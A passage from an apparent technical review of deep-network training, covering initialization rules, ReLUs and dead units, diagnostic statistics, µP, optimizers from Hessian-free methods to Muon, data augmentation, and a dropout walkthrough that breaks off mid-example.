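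Tanh networks with initial weights drawn from the usual range also saturated, starting with the lowest layer and moving up, and Glorot and Bengio could not explain why. Kumar points out that when every layer cuts the variance to a third, the lowest layer has the largest total inputs and is therefore closest to the flat parts of the tanh curve. However, this calculation applies only to the untrained network, in which even the lowest layer is far from saturated. It may explain the order in which the layers saturate, but not why their weights grow enough to saturate them.

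### Orthogonal starting weights

Even with the corrected range, independent random weights stretch some directions and shrink others. Glorot and Bengio found that a layer scaled small changes in its input by an average factor of about 0.5 with the usual range and 0.8 with the corrected one. The uneven stretching explains most of the gap between 0.8 and 1.

Saxe and colleagues multiplied together many such matrices, each 1,000 by 1,000. As they multiplied more matrices, the product shrank most directions almost to nothing and stretched a few enormously. The average size of a signal stayed the same, but an error signal passed back through such a network loses nearly all its detail.

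Random orthogonal matrices avoid this, because their products are orthogonal too. One can be made by filling a matrix with independent Gaussian random numbers and applying the standard QR decomposition, which turns its columns into perpendicular vectors of length 1. In the tests with linear networks of up to 100 layers, the advantage of orthogonal matrices over scaled independent weights grew with depth. It was still modest at around six layers, a typical depth for large applications at the time.

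The result does not hold exactly for nonlinear networks, because activation functions distort the signal. Saxe and colleagues multiplied the orthogonal weights of a 100-layer tanh network by a constant called the gain. With a gain below 1, signals died out. With a gain of 1, a substantial share of directions were neither greatly stretched nor greatly shrunk, despite the flattening of tanh. A gain slightly too high did less damage than one slightly too low. These calculations describe untrained networks, so they show that gradients can get through 100 tanh layers at the start of training, but not whether such a network will learn a task well.

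### Rectified linear units

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max(0, a), where a is its total input. Its slope is 1 when a is positive and 0 when a is negative. A ReLU with positive input therefore passes the error signal back without weakening it, whereas a sigmoid unit cuts the signal to a quarter or less.

In this line of work, ReLUs first appeared inside RBMs. A binary hidden unit can represent that a feature is present but not how strong it is. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, replaced each hidden unit with an unlimited number of copies that share its weights but have biases lowered by 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. More copies turn on as the input gets stronger. For a total input a, the average number of copies turned on is very close to log(1 + e^a), a smooth curve called the softplus. When a is 3, both are about 3.05.

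Each copy is still an ordinary binary unit, so the mathematics of the RBM still applies. Sampling all the copies would be slow, so Nair and Hinton approximated their total by adding random noise to a and setting negative results to zero. For fine-tuning by backpropagation, they dropped the noise, leaving max(0, a). They credit Jarrett and colleagues with testing the same function in convolutional networks in 2009.

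They compared the two types of unit on NORB, a set of stereo photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds. The networks had hidden layers of 4,000 and 2,000 units.

| Pretrained layers | ReLUs | Binary units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| First | 16.5% | 18.8% |
| Both | 15.2% | 18.8% |

ReLUs without pretraining made fewer errors than binary units with it. Pretraining still helped the ReLUs, however, by 2.4 points.

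### What ReLUs did to the benefit of pretraining

A year later, *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) tested ReLUs in ordinary supervised networks, with and without pretraining by denoising autoencoders. The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, except on NORB, where they used Nair and Hinton's layer sizes. One of the datasets, NISTP, is a very large set of distorted handwritten characters in 62 classes.

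| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NORB | NISTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training images | 50,000 | 50,000 | 233,172 | 81.9 million |
| Tanh, pretrained | 1.16% | 50.79% | 17.66% | 35.89% |
| Tanh, not pretrained | 1.57% | 52.62% | 19.29% | 36.46% |
| ReLU, pretrained | 1.20% | 49.96% | 16.46% | 32.86% |
| ReLU, not pretrained | 1.43% | 50.86% | 16.40% | 32.64% |

Glorot and colleagues conclude that pretraining brings "almost no improvement" with ReLUs. That is accurate for the two larger data sets, but on the two smaller ones pretraining still reduced error by 0.23 and 0.9 points, about half as much as it did with tanh units.

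The number of labels mattered in their other experiments too. With only a small share of the NORB labels, pretraining on all the images helped ReLU networks a great deal, but the benefit disappeared as the share approached 100%. They also trained networks to predict the star ratings of restaurant reviews, using 10,000 labelled and 300,000 unlabelled reviews. The typical error was 0.746 stars with pretraining and at least 0.833 without it.

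On NORB with all its labels, Nair and Hinton found a clear benefit from pretraining, while Glorot and colleagues found none. The most obvious difference between the studies is that Nair and Hinton pretrained with RBMs and Glorot and colleagues with denoising autoencoders. Networks pretrained with RBMs also had the lowest error of all, 15.2%. So ReLUs made pretraining much less important when labels were plentiful, but the evidence from 2011 did not show that it had become useless.

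Glorot and colleagues tested whether the flat half of the ReLU might block learning by comparing it with the softplus, which is never completely flat. On NORB without pretraining, the softplus gave an error of 17.68%, and the error fell steadily to 16.40% as they sharpened its bend into that of a ReLU. They suggest that zeros do no harm as long as some units in each layer are on, because the error signal then goes to the units responsible for the output.

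About half of the activations in an untrained ReLU network are zero. After training on MNIST, 83% were zero, partly because of a small penalty on activations.

Speech researchers soon reported similar results on large tasks. In *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013) trained ReLU networks on 300 hours of telephone conversations without pretraining and got lower word error rates than with sigmoidal units. *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing* reports that very deep ReLU networks, trained from random weights on several hundred machines, also outperformed sigmoid networks of the same shape.

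### The missing factor of two

Glorot and Bengio's derivation assumes units that pass on their total input nearly unchanged, but a ReLU sets half of its possible inputs to zero. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) corrected the rule for this.

Let y be the total input of a unit in one layer and x = max(0, y) its output. With zero biases and weights distributed symmetrically around zero, y is positive half the time. Setting the negative half to zero removes half of the average square:

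E[x²] = ½ Var(y)

The next layer adds up n such outputs, each multiplied by a weight. The outputs of a ReLU do not have a mean of zero, so the size of the sum depends on their average square, not their variance:

Var(next y) = n × Var(w) × E[x²] = ½ × n × Var(w) × Var(y)

For the variance to stay constant, Var(w) must be 2/n, where n is the number of inputs, so the standard deviation is √(2/n). In the backward pass, the activation function's slope is 1 for half of the units and 0 for the rest, so the variance of the error signal picks up the same factor of ½. The condition is again Var(w) = 2/n, but n now counts the outputs. Either version works, because the mismatches between neighbouring layers mostly cancel over the whole network, leaving only a ratio between the widths at its two ends.

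The next table shows what happens to the variance in ReLU networks with layers of equal width.

| Rule | Var(w) | Factor per layer | After 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual range before 2010 | 1/(3n) | 1/6 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Glorot and Bengio | 1/n | 1/2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| He and colleagues | 2/n | 1 | 1 |

Without the factor of 2, the variance shrinks to about a millionth of its original value over 20 layers, and a typical signal shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size.

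A loss of this size slowed training but did not prevent it. He and colleagues trained a 22-layer convolutional network on ImageNet with each rule. Both worked, although the error began to fall earlier with the new one. With 30 layers, the older rule failed completely and only the new one trained the network. A 14-layer network reached nearly the same final error under both rules, 33.90% and 33.82%.

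The rule also explains why convolutional networks with more than about eight convolutional layers had been hard to train from weights with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, a common choice at the time. The VGG team at Oxford had got around this by training a shallower network first and using its weights to start the deeper ones. Kaiming He and colleagues calculated that in one of these networks, with ten convolutional layers, the fixed value made the gradient reaching the second layer about 17,000 times too small.

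A 30-layer network trained, but its error was 38.56%, well above that of the 14-layer network. Later designs with normalization layers and residual connections made such depths worthwhile.

### Dead units

A ReLU is dead if its total input is negative for every training example. Its output and slope are then always zero, so its weights and bias get zero gradient, and training on the labels cannot directly repair it. One overly large update can cause this, for example by making the bias strongly negative.

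A whole layer can also be off from the start, which stops gradients from reaching the layers below it. With zero biases and symmetric random weights, each unit is off for a given input with probability ½, so a layer of n units is entirely off with probability 1/2^n. In a network with 20 layers of four units, the chance that a given input gets through every layer is (15/16)^20, or 28%. With ten units per layer it is 98%, and with hundreds of units failure is practically impossible. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) considers the stricter case of a network that is dead for all inputs. The probability of this approaches 1 as depth increases at a fixed width, but increasing the width as well can prevent that.

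In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) analysed a simplified model of one unit and found that single units can die during training whatever their starting weights. In their simulations with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, units in layers without residual connections were usually active for less than half of the inputs by the end of training, and this share tended to be lower in layers closer to the output.

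A unit that is inactive at one step may become active later, because other examples or changes in the layers below can make its input positive. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that inactive units are common at individual steps but that few stay inactive throughout training. A few such dead units do little harm, but many reduce what the network can learn.

The leaky ReLU, introduced by Maas and colleagues, avoids a slope of zero by multiplying negative inputs by a small constant, such as 0.01. It barely changed their accuracy, which suggests that dead units were not a serious problem in their networks. He and colleagues let backpropagation learn the constant. This lowered the error of their 14-layer network from 33.82% to 32.64%, but the improvement may come more from the function's flexible shape than from preventing dead units. With a starting slope of s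 for negative inputs, their rule becomes Var(w) = 2/((1 + s²)n), which gives 2/n for a ReLU and 1/n for a linear unit.

### Which statistics to record

The loss alone seldom reveals why a deep network is not learning. Activations and gradients, measured separately for each layer, usually narrow down the cause. A practical routine is:

1. Set aside a few hundred examples and use the same ones for every measurement.
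2. Before training, run one forward and one backward pass. Record the standard deviation of the total inputs and of the error signals in each layer, and divide each figure by that of the layer before it. The ratios should be close to 1.
3. Count how many examples the untrained network assigns to each class.
4. During training, record the mean, the standard deviation and a high percentile of each layer's activations. For ReLUs, also record the share of examples on which each unit is on.
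5. Record the size of the weight gradients in each layer, leaving out any penalty on large weights, and compare the size of each update with that of the weights.

| What the measurements show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Total inputs shrink by a constant ratio per layer before training | Starting weights too small. A ratio of 0.71 in a ReLU network points to a missing factor of 2, and 0.58 in a tanh network to the old range |
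| Activations grow from layer to layer, or the loss becomes infinite | Starting weights or learning rate too large, or inputs not rescaled |
| Top sigmoid layer near 0, loss stuck at the level of guessing from class frequencies | Saturation of the top layer |
| Tanh outputs pile up near −1 and 1, starting in the lowest layer | Saturation spreading upwards |
| A ReLU is off for every example in check after check | Dead unit |
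| Weights change only by shrinking towards zero | Vanishing gradient hidden by a weight penalty |

If the loss is the negative log probability of the correct label and there are ten equally common classes, assigning equal probability to each class gives a loss of log 10, or about 2.30. A loss that stays at this value means the network is not using its input to predict the label.

The vanishing gradient is easy to miss for two reasons. Glorot and Bengio found that weight gradients can be equal in all layers even though the error signals shrink, so it is important to record both. He et al. add that a penalty on large weights contributes its own gradient, so the total may look normal even when no gradient from the loss reaches the layer.

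The class counts in step 3 can reveal a problem that well-scaled weights don't fix. In *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2026) found that deep, untrained ReLU networks tend to assign nearly all inputs to a single class, which varies with the random seed. The hidden activations for all inputs drift away from zero together and end up on the same side of the boundary between the classes. Early in training, the network is then much more accurate on the favoured class than on the others, even if the data are balanced. Settings chosen from short trial runs may therefore suit only that class. In their analysis, placing normalization layers after the activation function instead of before it balances the initial predictions.

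### Scaling rules for large models

The rules of 2010 and 2015 are still in use. According to *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023), PyTorch, a widely used programming library, offers both as Xavier and Kaiming initialization, after their lead authors' first names.

A full-sized large language model is too expensive to train repeatedly with different settings, so developers look for good settings on a small model and transfer them to the large one. With ordinary scaling, the best learning rate changes with the width of the network, so this transfer fails.

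The maximal update parametrization (µP), which Greg Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses this by scaling the learning rate as well as the starting weights. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), hidden weights in a network of width n start with a variance of 1/n, and their learning rate is a base value divided by n.

As a model gets wider, the starting weights and the learning rate have to shrink by different factors because of how the terms in a unit's total input add up. The starting weights are random, so the contributions from a unit's n inputs partly cancel, and the total grows only with √n. Updates each push the total in a particular direction, so their contributions add up in proportion to n. Large models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that gives every weight an update of roughly the same size. A model 16 times as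 wide therefore needs starting weights with a standard deviation four times smaller and a learning rate 16 times smaller.

*Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred language models, used µP to choose settings on a small model. It started from a standard deviation of 0.035 for the initial weights and a learning rate of 0.0248, then adjusted both for the width of the large model. In the output layers, it also scaled both values by the square root of depth to keep activations from growing. Activations grow in networks with residual connections because every block adds its output to a running sum. If 64 blocks each add independent numbers with a variance of 1, the sum has a standard deviation of 8. Dividing each block's output by 8 brings this back to 1.

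µP does not make tuning unnecessary. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that extensive tests in 2025 confirmed that settings transfer but also found that the transfer is sensitive to some details of the network's design. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent evidence that µP helps mainly in the early stages of training, and that developers have to adjust the penalty on large weights as well if the benefit is to last longer.

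## Choosing an optimizer that works without pretraining

Well-scaled starting weights let error signals reach every layer, but training can still be extremely slow. A common cause is ill-conditioning, meaning the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, and some optimizers handle uneven curvature better than others. In 2010 and 2013, researchers used better optimizers to train, without pretraining, the deep autoencoders that had seemed to need it.

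### A valley with two weights

Suppose the loss depends on two weights, x and y:

L = ½(100x² + y²)

The minimum is at x = y = 0. The curvature, which is the rate at which the gradient changes, is 100 along x and 1 along y, so their ratio, the condition number, is 100. The loss surface is a narrow valley with steep sides along x and a nearly flat floor along y.

The gradients are 100x and y, so an update with learning rate ε multiplies x by 1 − 100ε and y by 1 − ε. If ε is above 0.02, x overshoots the minimum by more each time and the loss grows without bound. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate for both weights.

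Starting from x = y = 1 with ε = 0.01, the first update takes x to 0 and cuts the loss from 50.5 to 0.49. But y shrinks by only 1% per update, so it takes 459 updates to fall to 0.01. With the best fixed learning rate, about 0.0198, both weights are within 0.01 of 0 after 231 updates.

Newton's method divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction. The steps are then 100x/100 = x and y/1 = y, and one update reaches the minimum.

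### Slow progress or a local minimum?

On a graph, the loss in this example drops by 99% immediately and then levels off. With a condition number of a million, it would fall by only about two millionths per update on the valley floor. Someone watching the graph could easily mistake this for a local minimum. In *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, Martens (2010) argues that most failures to fit the training data with deep networks are "false local minima" of this kind.

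He gives two examples of how such valleys arise. In the first, two units in a layer have nearly identical weights. Making them differ changes the loss very little at first, so the gradient in that direction is tiny, but the curvature is tiny too, so Newton's method would take a large step. The second is the vanishing gradient. Second derivatives in the lower layers shrink along with the gradients, so dividing by the curvature largely restores the size of the updates.

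Saddle points can also stall training. Arjovsky (2015), in *Saddle-free Hessian-free Optimization*, says they are very common in deep networks and warns that second-order methods, which use curvature, can be drawn towards them. The loss curve can flatten at either a saddle point or a local minimum. One way to tell them apart is to continue training from the same weights with an optimizer that handles curvature better. If the loss soon falls well below the plateau without first rising, the weights were probably not at a local minimum.

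### The Hessian-free method

Newton's method needs the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. The MNIST autoencoder of 2006 has about 2.8 million weights, so its Hessian has about 8 trillion entries. The Hessian-free method, which optimization researchers had studied for decades, uses curvature without ever storing this matrix. In Martens's version, each update has four steps:

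1. Compute the gradient ∇f on the whole training set.
2. Approximate the loss around the current weights θ by a quadratic function of the proposed change p: q(p) = f(θ) + ∇fᵀp + ½pᵀBp, where B is a curvature matrix.
3. Search for the p that minimizes q, using conjugate gradients.
4. Add p to the weights and compare the actual fall in the loss with the fall that q predicted.

**Curvature products.** Conjugate gradients never need B itself, only its product with one vector d at a time. For the Hessian H, this product is the change in the gradient over a small step along d:

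Hd ≈ [∇f(θ + εd) − ∇f(θ)] / ε

Estimating the product of the Hessian and a vector by finite differences takes one extra gradient computation. Martens used an exact method that takes a similar amount of computation, and replaced the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs. This matrix never has negative curvature, and it gave better updates in all his tests.

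**Conjugate gradients** minimize q along one direction at a time, choosing each so that moving along it doesn't undo the earlier minimizations. An exact solution could take as many steps as there are weights, so Martens stopped each run once progress slowed. Starting each run from the previous update's solution improved performance by an order of magnitude.

**Damping** keeps the updates within the region where q resembles the loss. In a nearly flat direction, the minimum of q can be very far away. Martens therefore added a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which shortens the steps most where the curvature is low. In the two-weight valley, λ = 1 would halve the step along y but shorten the step along x by only 1%. He multiplied λ by 3/2 if the loss fell by less than a quarter of the predicted decrease, and by 2/3 if it fell by more than three quarters.

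Martens computed the curvature products on mini-batches of 5,000 to 7,500 examples and kept the same mini-batch throughout each search. Training rarely took more than 200 updates, though each update could require hundreds of curvature products.

### Results on the deep autoencoders

Martens trained the three image autoencoders of 2006 from random weights. He used sparse initialization, which gives each unit only 15 nonzero incoming weights, so that units differ from one another without saturating. For comparison, he reran the original pretraining and fine-tuning for much longer than Hinton and Salakhutdinov had. The table gives squared reconstruction errors.

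| Images | Error | Pretrained, original method | Random, Hessian-free | Pretrained, Hessian-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | Training | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Curves | Test | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| MNIST | Training | 2.31 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| MNIST | Test | 2.72 | 2.78 | 2.46 |
| MNIST, weight penalty | Training | 2.07 | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| MNIST, weight penalty | Test | 2.61 | 2.55 | 2.28 |

On the curves data, the randomly initialized network trained with the Hessian-free method had about a quarter of the test error of the pretrained network trained without it. When both networks used the method, pretraining made no clear difference. On MNIST without a weight penalty, pretraining hardly changed the training error but lowered the test error from 2.78 to 2.46, which fits the view that it also acts as a regularizer.

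Martens could not reproduce the pretraining result on faces. With a weight penalty, his randomly initialized network had a test error of 122, close to the figure reported in 2006.

These experiments changed both the optimizer and the starting weights, so they do not show how much each contributed.

### Momentum

Momentum is a much simpler way to speed up progress along a valley floor. It keeps a velocity v, a decaying sum of past updates:

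v_new = μv − ε∇f(θ)

θ_new = θ + v_new

The momentum coefficient μ lies between 0 and 1. Along the valley floor, successive gradients point the same way, so the velocity builds up to at most 1/(1 − μ) times a plain gradient descent step, or 100 times when μ = 0.99. Across the valley, the gradients keep changing sign and partly cancel.

For a quadratic loss with condition number R, a suitable momentum coefficient μ reduces the number of updates needed by a factor of about √R. In the two-weight valley, with learning rate ε = 0.01 and μ = 9/11, both weights are within 0.01 of the minimum after 57 updates, compared with 459 without momentum.

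Nesterov's version computes the gradient at the point to which the velocity is about to carry the weights:

v_new = μv − ε∇f(θ + μv)

This corrects a bad velocity sooner. In *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (2013), Sutskever, Martens and colleagues showed that on a quadratic loss, Nesterov's version is the same as ordinary momentum with μ replaced by μ(1 − ελ), where λ is now the curvature. In the example, the effective μ is 0 along x and 0.81 along y. With ordinary momentum, x reaches 0 after one update and then overshoots to −0.82. With Nesterov's version, x stays at 0 and y keeps nearly all its momentum.

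### The experiments of 2013

Sutskever and colleagues trained the same autoencoders with sigmoid units, sparse initialization and 750,000 updates on mini-batches of 200 images. They raised the momentum coefficient μ from 0.5 to 0.9 after 1,000 updates and 0.99 after about 12,000, capping it at a fixed maximum. For the last 1,000 updates they lowered μ to 0.9, which let the weights settle in the steep directions. This final reduction cut the MNIST error from 1.20 to 0.73, but lowering μ earlier made the final result worse.

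They reported only training errors, because their question was about optimization. The table shows the best result for each kind of momentum.

| Images | No momentum | Ordinary momentum | Nesterov momentum | Hessian-free, 2010 | Hessian-free, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.074 | 0.11 | 0.058 |
| MNIST | 2.1 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Faces | 36.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 12.9 | 7.5 |

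The 2010 results for MNIST and faces come from runs without early stopping. Martens used a weight penalty in some runs, and the improved Hessian-free method used a different amount of computation, so small differences mean little. Still, momentum closed nearly all of the gap between plain gradient descent and the Hessian-free method.

Without momentum, the networks learned but ended with errors three to six times higher. Halving the starting weights did far more damage, raising the error on the curves from 0.074 to 16, and the network learned nothing useful. Doubling the weights raised the error only to 0.083, and quadrupling them raised it to 0.35.

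Momentum also helped recurrent networks. In one task, a network had to add two marked numbers from a sequence of about 80 steps. The best momentum setting reduced the share of wrong answers from 39% to 0.025%.

### What this implies about pretraining

The autoencoder results support the view that pretraining had solved an optimization problem. The difficulty came from the starting weights and the optimizer, and fixing those directly worked better than pretraining. On the Curves dataset, gradient descent from well-scaled random weights reached a training error of 0.48 even without momentum, compared with 0.74 for Martens's pretrained network after its original fine-tuning.

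The results also weaken the claim that random starts usually lead to poor local minima. Randomly initialized networks reached very low training errors once their initial weights had the right scale and the optimizer could follow the valleys of the error surface.

Results on autoencoders are weaker evidence about classifiers. Every layer of an autoencoder must pass on detailed information, so poor lower layers cause a high training error. In a classifier, the top layers can often make up for poor lower layers on the training images. MNIST classifiers usually had almost no training error left to remove, so a better optimizer could not replace whatever pretraining did to reduce test error. Martens limited his conclusion about under-fitting to autoencoders.

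### Adam and the limits of treating weights separately

Most deep networks today train with Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2015, or with its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average s of its square:

m_new = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

s_new = β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

The update subtracts η × m/(√s + δ) from the weight, where η is the learning rate and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each update, separately from the gradient.

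At x = y = 1 in the two-weight valley, the gradients are 100 and 1, but Adam's first update moves both weights by about η (after a standard correction for starting both averages at zero). Large differences in gradient size between layers therefore matter much less with Adam than with plain gradient descent.

Adam's rescaling helps less when the valley runs diagonally. Rotating the example by 45 degrees gives L = ½(50.5x² + 99xy + 50.5y²). The condition number is still 100, but the curvature along each weight's axis is now 50.5, so scaling the two weights separately can't reduce it.

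### Matrix-based optimizers

Newer optimizers treat each layer's weights as a matrix, which lets them rescale combinations of weights. SOAP finds suitable directions from the correlations among the rows and among the columns of past gradients. It then rotates the gradient into those directions, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back.

Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Muon* (2024), is simpler. It computes a momentum matrix M for a weight matrix and then orthogonalizes M. Like any matrix, M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains their strengths, called singular values. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, so a direction with a singular value of 0.01 gets about as large an update as one with a singular value of 1.

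Computing this decomposition exactly would be slow. Muon instead scales M down to a matrix X and repeats the following step, usually five times:

X_new = 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two, and the other three steps keep it between about 0.7 and 1.1, which is accurate enough in practice.

Carlson, Cevher and Carin (2015) used an early version of this idea in *Stochastic Spectral Descent for Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, where they orthogonalized the gradient estimates from contrastive divergence. On artificial data, their method reached its final likelihood in about a tenth as many updates as ordinary gradient descent.

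Developers now use Muon for some of the largest language models. *Gram Newton-Schulz* lists Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 as examples. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using Muon for most of the model because it converges faster and more stably, and AdamW for the input embeddings, the output layer and the normalization weights.

### Comparing optimizers fairly

Whether Muon beats AdamW depends partly on whether the comparison fixes the amount of data or the training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained small language and image models with both optimizers. Given the same data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. Given the same training time, Muon remained ahead on images, but AdamW was ahead on language by 3% to 7% in average loss over training. Muon's updates took more than half the training time.

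That overhead depends on the batch size, because orthogonalizing a matrix takes the same work however many examples went into the gradient. The language models in this test used only 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) per update, while large models use millions. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and batches of up to 100 million tokens. Muon and SOAP reached lower losses than AdamW, whose results got worse as the batches grew. In the largest model, Muon with doubled batches raised the average coding score from 59.0 to 63.5 but lowered the mathematics score from 84.0 to 80.8.

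Martens's approach may still be useful. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, used the full Gauss-Newton matrix to train language models of up to 150 million parameters. With very large batches, this method reached a target loss in 54 updates, compared with 292 for SOAP. A version that ignored curvature between layers needed 78. Each update took far too much computation for practical use, so the result mainly shows how much optimizers could still improve.

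Curvature products are now feasible for much larger models. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) computed them for models with up to 100 billion parameters, and each product took roughly as much computation as two gradients. They also found that approximating the Hessian layer by layer can be badly inaccurate, although the result of Abreu and colleagues suggests that ignoring the links between layers need not slow training much.

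For a new network, a well-tuned AdamW is a sensible baseline. Jordan and colleagues say that anyone replacing it with Muon should need to tune only Muon's learning rate. But poor settings can raise the loss. When Akhtar and colleagues picked one of 23 tested configurations at random, the average loss over training was 13.7% above the best for Muon and 7.5% above the best for AdamW.

A short trial on the actual task is therefore better evidence than a published ranking. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a family of Portuguese language models, compared the two options on about 25 billion tokens. It chose Muon combined with AdamW after gradient size fluctuated less from step to step, by 0.077 against 0.191 on its measure. Steadier gradients do not guarantee a better model, so the trial should also compare loss on held-out data at equal training time. If the model will later be fine-tuned,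 the trial should include that stage too, because *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that the better optimizer for fine-tuning changes with the amount of pretraining data.

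## Supplying data and computing power, and limiting overfitting

Good starting weights and a good optimizer help a network fit its training data. But MNIST classifiers already classified almost all of their training images correctly, so the remaining problem was overfitting, where pretraining still had an advantage. Between 2010 and 2012, researchers showed that two other methods also reduced test error in deep networks: making more training images by distorting the existing ones, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Both worked best with large networks and long training runs, which graphics cards made practical.

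### The MNIST record of 2010

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier, Schmidhuber and colleagues at the Swiss institute IDSIA asked whether plain backpropagation fails in deep networks or just needs more training time. Their networks were fully connected, with two to nine hidden layers of tanh units and initial weights drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05. They trained the networks by backpropagation without pretraining or momentum, updating the weights after every image and reducing the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.000001.

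At the start of every epoch, a program applied new random deformations to all 60,000 training images. It rotated or slanted each digit by up to 15 degrees, or up to 7.5 degrees for 1s and 7s because they look alike, and changed its height and width by up to 15 or 20%. It also applied an elastic distortion, which shifts every pixel by a random amount but smooths the shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together. This imitates the small uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand. The network rarely saw the same image twice, so it could not simply memorize the training set.

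A graphics card performs the same operation on many numbers at once, which is what a neural network layer requires. The card that Cireşan and colleagues used ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as the computer's main processor. Their best network still took 114.5 hours to train, and would have taken about six months on the processor alone.

| Hidden layers | Units per hidden layer, from the input up | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
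|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 1,000 in each | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best earlier error rates were 0.39%, from a convolutional network with unsupervised pretraining, and 0.40%, from one without it. Cireşan and colleagues call their 0.35% significantly better, but the difference is only four or five images out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. It is more remarkable that a plain, fully connected network matched convolutional networks. The table doesn't show how much depth contributed, because the networks with two to five hidden layers got larger as they got deeper.

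The network with nine hidden layers learned well, whereas the Montreal networks of Erhan and colleagues had failed with five. Longer training is one likely reason. Cireşan and colleagues report more than 10¹⁵ weight updates per network. For their largest network, that means over 80 million images, compared with at most three million in Montreal. The starting weights also differed. For layers of 1,000 units, the range used in Montreal would have been ±0.032, and Glorot and Bengio's rule gives ±0.055. Cireşan and colleagues chose ±0.05, which is close to the rule's value, although they did not derive it from the rule.

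### Why 0.35% and 1.25% are not comparable

The DBN's test error of 1.25% is more than three times that of the 2010 network, but it comes from the permutation-invariant version of the task, which excludes any use of image geometry. The 2010 network was trained on digits that had been rotated and bent. These transformations depend on which pixels are neighbours, information that was not available to the DBN.

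In a follow-up study, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) trained small networks with a single hidden layer of 800 units. Seven networks trained on the original digits had test errors between 1.72% and 1.91%, while another seven trained on continually deformed digits had errors between 0.62% and 0.72%. A shallow network trained on deformed digits therefore made only about half as many errors as the DBN. Deformation reduced the error by about 1.1 percentage points, and using five large hidden layers instead of the single small one reduced it by another third of a point.

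So pretraining was not needed for a very low error on MNIST, provided that researchers knew how to produce realistic extra examples. These studies did not test whether pretraining would have helped the same networks on the same deformed digits. In the InfiniteMNIST experiments, Erhan and colleagues found that pretrained networks kept their lead across ten million distorted digits, but the randomly initialized networks used for comparison started from the smaller weights.

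The 2011 study also reduced the record error rate to 0.31% by averaging the outputs of seven deep networks. Six were trained on digits rescaled to different widths, so the networks tended to make different mistakes.

Making new examples by altering old ones is now called data augmentation. It works only if the label remains correct after the alteration. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a network trained on such images learns from wrong labels. This can go unnoticed if the validation images were altered in the same way. Cireşan and colleagues chose among their networks by comparing their error on the undeformed training images, which reveals excessive distortion.

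### Dropout step by step

Many tasks have no convenient way to make extra examples. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues proposed a regularizer that needs no knowledge of the data. It leaves out each hidden unit with probability ½ for each training example.

Suppose three hidden units have outputs of 2, 1 and 4, and feed an output unit through weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.25. The output unit simply adds up its inputs, so with all the hidden units present it produces 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The label is also 1, and the loss is half the squared difference. One training step with dropout then works as follows:

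1. Toss a coin for each hidden unit. Suppose the second unit drops out and the others stay.
2. Run the forward pass without it. The output is 1 + 1 = 2.
3. Run the backward pass through the same reduced network. The error signal is 2 − 1 = 1, so the gradients of the three weights are 2, 0 and 4. No error signal reaches the second unit, so the weights leading into it also get no gradient.
4. Update the weights. With a learning rate of 0.01, they become 0.48, −1 and 0.21.
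5. Put the second unit back and toss the coins again for the next example.

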